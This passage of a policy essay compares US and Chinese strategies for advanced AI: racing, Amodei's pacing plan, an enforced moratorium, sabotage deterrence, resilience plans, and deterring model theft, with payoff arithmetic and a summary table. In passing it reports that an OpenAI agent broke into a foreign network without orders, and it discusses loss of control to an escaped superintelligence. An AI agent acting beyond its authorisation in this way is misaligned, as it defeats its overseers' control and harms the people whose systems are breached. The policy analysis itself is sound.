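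Amodei would also protect the lead by restricting what China can buy. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that he wants to block sales of chip-making equipment to China and crack down on smuggling and on remote use of American chips. These controls would make it less risky for the United States to slow down, but they also give Beijing a reason to regard the whole plan as hostile.

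Congressman Greg Casar thinks Amodei's plan is too weak and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei has a plan to align AI but not the officials who could shut it off. Le Pogam is right that an agency with that power could abuse it, but without one, a few executives would make the same decisions with less supervision.

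### A moratorium with enforcement

Barnett and Scher want governments to build and eventually use an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. Their best argument is that building the switch doesn't commit anyone to using it. A government that doubts the danger of losing control of AI might still want to be able to stop its development in an emergency, and the monitoring this requires would also help against terrorists.

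They rate an eventual halt as having a low risk of loss of control, misuse and war, and a medium risk of locking in a bad political order. These ratings are their own judgements. They admit that a halt would be hard to carry out and isn't a complete strategy, since researchers might need decades to make it safe to resume AI development.

A moratorium relies on the threat of penalties for any state that breaks it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if the penalties are worse than the burden of complying, careful developers gain an advantage over reckless ones. The threat fails if violations are hard to detect, or if the violator expects to become too powerful to punish.

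A treaty would need 67 votes in the US Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democrats in the Senate elected in November 2026, so at least 11 Republicans would have to vote for it. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, calls a treaty a "non-starter" for this reason. In an interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Harris says he expects that an AI disaster that kills many people will instead lead Trump and Xi to make a deal directly. He warns that nobody yet has the technology to verify such a deal.

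Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, also thinks firm commitments between the two countries might need "some accident or crisis". Both may be right, but a disaster is a bad time to start negotiating. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the players did not know during the first days of the crisis whether to treat China as an attacker or an ally.

### Does a treaty need a threat behind it?

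The RAND game between two countries gives a rough estimate of when a treaty needs penalties and how large they must be. Each country earns 60 if both hold back. If racing does a shared harm of 40, a country that cheats earns 44, so the treaty needs no penalties as long as each side is sure that the other is complying. If the shared harm is 10, the cheater earns 74, so the treaty needs penalties averaging more than 14 per violation. The penalty would have to exceed 28 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 70 if they catch one in five.

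Penalties can help even when a country wouldn't benefit from cheating, because they reassure nervous governments. If the shared harm is 40 and any country that races can expect to lose a further 12 in penalties, a country should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 70 per cent likely to race. Without penalties, that threshold is 40 per cent.

The ABM Treaty worked for three decades without listing any penalties for violations. Each side could watch the other by satellite and respond to cheating by building more missiles. A national missile defence would have taken years to build, so a cheater could not have gained much before the other side reacted.

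With AI, the equivalent response to cheating would be to start racing again. That deters cheating only if the other countries can notice and catch up before the cheater wins. A treaty that stops development well short of dangerous abilities can therefore work with a weaker threat than one that lets countries stop just short of them, but it also requires them to give up more.

### A sabotage standoff

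States could threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects without agreeing on anything first, which is the main attraction of MAIM. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of loss of control in such a standoff as medium and the risk of war as high. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that both a standoff and an unrestrained race could escalate to nuclear war, and they can't tell which is more likely to.

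They consider deterrence most worth trying when strong evidence shows that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance is close. But by then the rival would have little time to understand the threat and comply. Governments that want a sabotage threat to deter a rival, and not merely to justify an attack, have to make it early, when the evidence is weaker.

The threat also fails if the leading state protects its projects well enough. Several other proposals recommend that it do exactly that.

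### Resilience without slowing down

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter the military abilities that AI gives to rivals. The strategy is meant to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the AI race takes and to keep later leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it.

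Mazarr proposes a similar plan called "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr emphasizes resilience throughout society most of all, including better cybersecurity, stronger infrastructure, training for the public, and practice at keeping services running when systems fail.

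Both plans rely mainly on deterrence by denial, since a rival has less reason to attack a country that can withstand the attack. Mazarr adds deterrence by punishment, in which the United States would keep enough ways to retaliate that nobody could expect to get away with an AI-assisted attack. Neither plan requires anyone to decide when a rival has crossed a threshold, and a country can carry out most of either plan alone.

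Resilience might even help a country that reaches advanced AI second. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares reaching advanced AI to a sprint before a marathon. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year. The leader starts two years early but loses 40 a year to accidents and misuse, while the more resilient follower loses 15. The leader is 120 ahead when the follower starts, but the follower closes the gap by 25 a year and overtakes it in just under five years.

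That example assumes the leader doesn't use its two years to dominate the follower. Mazarr thinks it couldn't, because superintelligence would arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, and discoveries would take years to test and manufacture. This argument is strong for submarines and missile defences, which take a long time to build, and weaker for cyberattacks.

Loss of control is a bigger gap. A country that can cope with blackouts and epidemics would suffer less from a limited accident, but it would have little protection against an escaped superintelligence. Mazarr counts research on controlling AI as part of resilience, but neither plan gives researchers more time to do it. A policy of not falling behind may also turn into a race if each government wants a margin for error, since two countries can't both be safely ahead.

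### Threatening thieves and saboteurs

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say the United States should deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging American AI. They consulted more than 20 experts and put a national deterrence strategy first in their table of priorities by importance, though a later heading puts it tenth. It isn't among their ten most cost-effective priorities, perhaps because so many government departments would have to agree on it.

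One proposal is a detailed, mostly secret policy to help officials choose a proportionate response, such as economic sanctions or diplomatic penalties. A shorter public statement would warn adversaries without specifying the exact response. The best argument for this approach is that without it, the United States may still retaliate after an attack, and so risk escalation without having deterred anyone.

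Threats of sanctions are credible because sanctions cost relatively little to impose, but a rival considering stealing a model must also expect to face them. If the stolen model would save the rival $10 billion and sanctions would cost it $20 billion, the threat works only if the rival thinks sanctions are more than 50 per cent likely. Gekker and colleagues say the United States can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack but finds it harder to prove this publicly.

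The two governments also disagree about what counts as theft. In September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American AI systems. Chinese companies could use the data for "distillation", or training one model on another's answers. China's commerce ministry called this standard industry practice and threatened to retaliate if the United States penalised Chinese laboratories.

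Denial should work better than punishment against theft, because sanctions can't make a thief give up what it has copied. Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to secure their models before training more powerful ones. Better security would also reduce the disadvantage of slowing down, since a rival could not copy the leader's work while the leader waited.

This policy is hard to combine with a sabotage standoff. If the United States promised to punish attacks on its own laboratories while preparing to attack Chinese ones, China would have no reason to see American sabotage as the enforcement of a shared rule.

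### Does talk of deterrence invite the race?

Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that a government that publicly calls its AI laboratories strategic assets may show adversaries how valuable and vulnerable those laboratories are. Announcing a plan to sabotage foreign laboratories could do more harm, because it gives rivals a reason to hide their work and finish quickly.

Chinese officials have been suspicious of much milder proposals. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as saying that they view any American initiative involving limits "as being a trap". At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Officials who respond this way to an offer of talks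 are unlikely to see a threat of sabotage as an invitation to show restraint.

In the spring of 2026, both governments became more interested in talking after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them, without any government having to make threats. They were alarmed partly by the dangers of the technology itself and partly by the possibility that one country might use Mythos as a cyberweapon against another. This is only one case, but it suggests that evidence of a shared danger may do more than threats to bring China into negotiations.

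Saying nothing is also risky, because a state can't respect a threshold it hasn't been told about. Governments could reduce the danger of provoking a race by explaining privately what they would consider intolerable and by offering assurances along with any threat.

### What Washington and Beijing want

In September 2026 Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop its progress because it was ahead. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson also rejected a moratorium because it would give up the advantage over China. Trump had softened a little by early November, when Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his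 government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

Xi Jinping sounds more worried about the technology. CBS News reports that he warned in June of a "loss of control". In July he said AI must always remain under human control, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). But he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase that seems aimed at American export controls.

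Beijing nevertheless rejects a slowdown as an American bid for dominance. The telecoms expert Ma Jihua told China's state-run Global Times that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running," according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. State media are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese experts privately believe. But the suspicion is understandable, because by one estimate China has only a seventh of America's computing power. A freeze at present levels would preserve that gap, and Amodei's export controls would widen it.

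Seth Center, who led the American delegation in 2024, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that more Chinese researchers now take the dangers seriously, but that Beijing may also see American hesitation as a chance to sell its own models worldwide. The research group Concordia AI found that China's monthly output of papers on advanced AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Yet only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

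The United States and China have agreed on a few narrow measures. In November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed at their September 2026 summit to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither agreement depends on a threat. The channel could be especially useful if an AI agent broke into a foreign network without orders, as an OpenAI agent did in Australia.

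The Korea Times' article on a safety deal argues that each side should next show the other what it fears and what it is doing about it. The article recommends keeping these talks separate from trade so that neither side can use safety as a bargaining chip. Before the September summit, officials instead included AI in their trade negotiations.

A treaty with strong penalties is therefore unlikely soon. Trump's remarks rank losing to China as the worst outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma, while Xi's warnings fit a Stag Hunt better. If both leaders are sincere, China needs assurance that the United States would hold back too, and the United States would have to see racing as more dangerous or less rewarding before it could honestly give that assurance.

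### Countries without a frontier project

Most countries have no chance of winning the race but would still suffer if an AI system escaped. In Tan's model, they are like a follower whose share of the prize is close to zero. They should therefore want the race to slow down, although a slowdown would delay their access to new medicines and cheaper services. A sabotage standoff would slow the race, but a war between the great powers would harm these countries, and those that host American data centres could become targets.

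Some of these countries have considerable influence. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them. Together, these suppliers could enforce a moratorium by withholding chips and machines, without military strikes. But they would need a great power's protection, and the United States already presses them to apply its export controls against China.

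Other governments have so far preferred declarations. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The Next Web reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, and China is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

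Declarations like these contain no threats, so they can't stop a government that is determined to race. They might still help a government that would rather hold back, if the alerts and outside tests give it better evidence of what others are doing.

### The policies compared

The reasoning supports racing least. Racing requires a lasting lead, reliable control of the AI system and rivals who don't attack, but trying to win makes control less likely and an attack more likely. An enforced moratorium would do most to prevent a loss of control, but it needs an agreement that neither Washington nor Beijing now wants. A sabotage standoff needs less agreement, but it depends on threats that might start a war.

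Several smaller measures make sense under almost any assumption. Governments can set up incident channels, fund research on verification and prepare for limited accidents without first deciding whether superintelligence would make its owner dominant. Protecting laboratories from theft makes sense under nearly as many assumptions, although the same defences would make a sabotage standoff harder to maintain. Slowing domestic AI development fits well with all of these measures, as long as the country's lead is long enough to absorb the delay.

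| Policy | Best case for it | Threat it relies on | What would make the threat fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for a lasting lead | A democracy gets superintelligence first and uses it well | Overwhelming power later, and punishment of attackers until then | Rivals catch up, steal the model or attack early, or the system escapes |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Safety research catches up while the United States stays ahead | Government power to block a company's models | Foreign companies don't slow down, or regulators favour the companies they supervise |
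| Moratorium with enforcement | Nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe | Penalties for states that cheat | Violations are hard to detect, or the cheater becomes too strong to punish |
| Sabotage standoff | Rivals restrain one another without a treaty | Disabling a project before it succeeds | The project is well hidden or protected, or its owner threatens war |
| AGI Rideout | The country avoids disaster whoever leads | Attacks that achieve little | A rival gains a decisive advantage too quickly to counter |
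| Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium | Neither side fears a sudden attack | Attacks that achieve little, and retaliation | Progress is sudden, or neither side trusts the other's promises |
| Deterring theft and sabotage | Fewer attacks on laboratories and a longer lead | Sanctions and other penalties | The government can't prove who did it, or the prize is worth the penalty |
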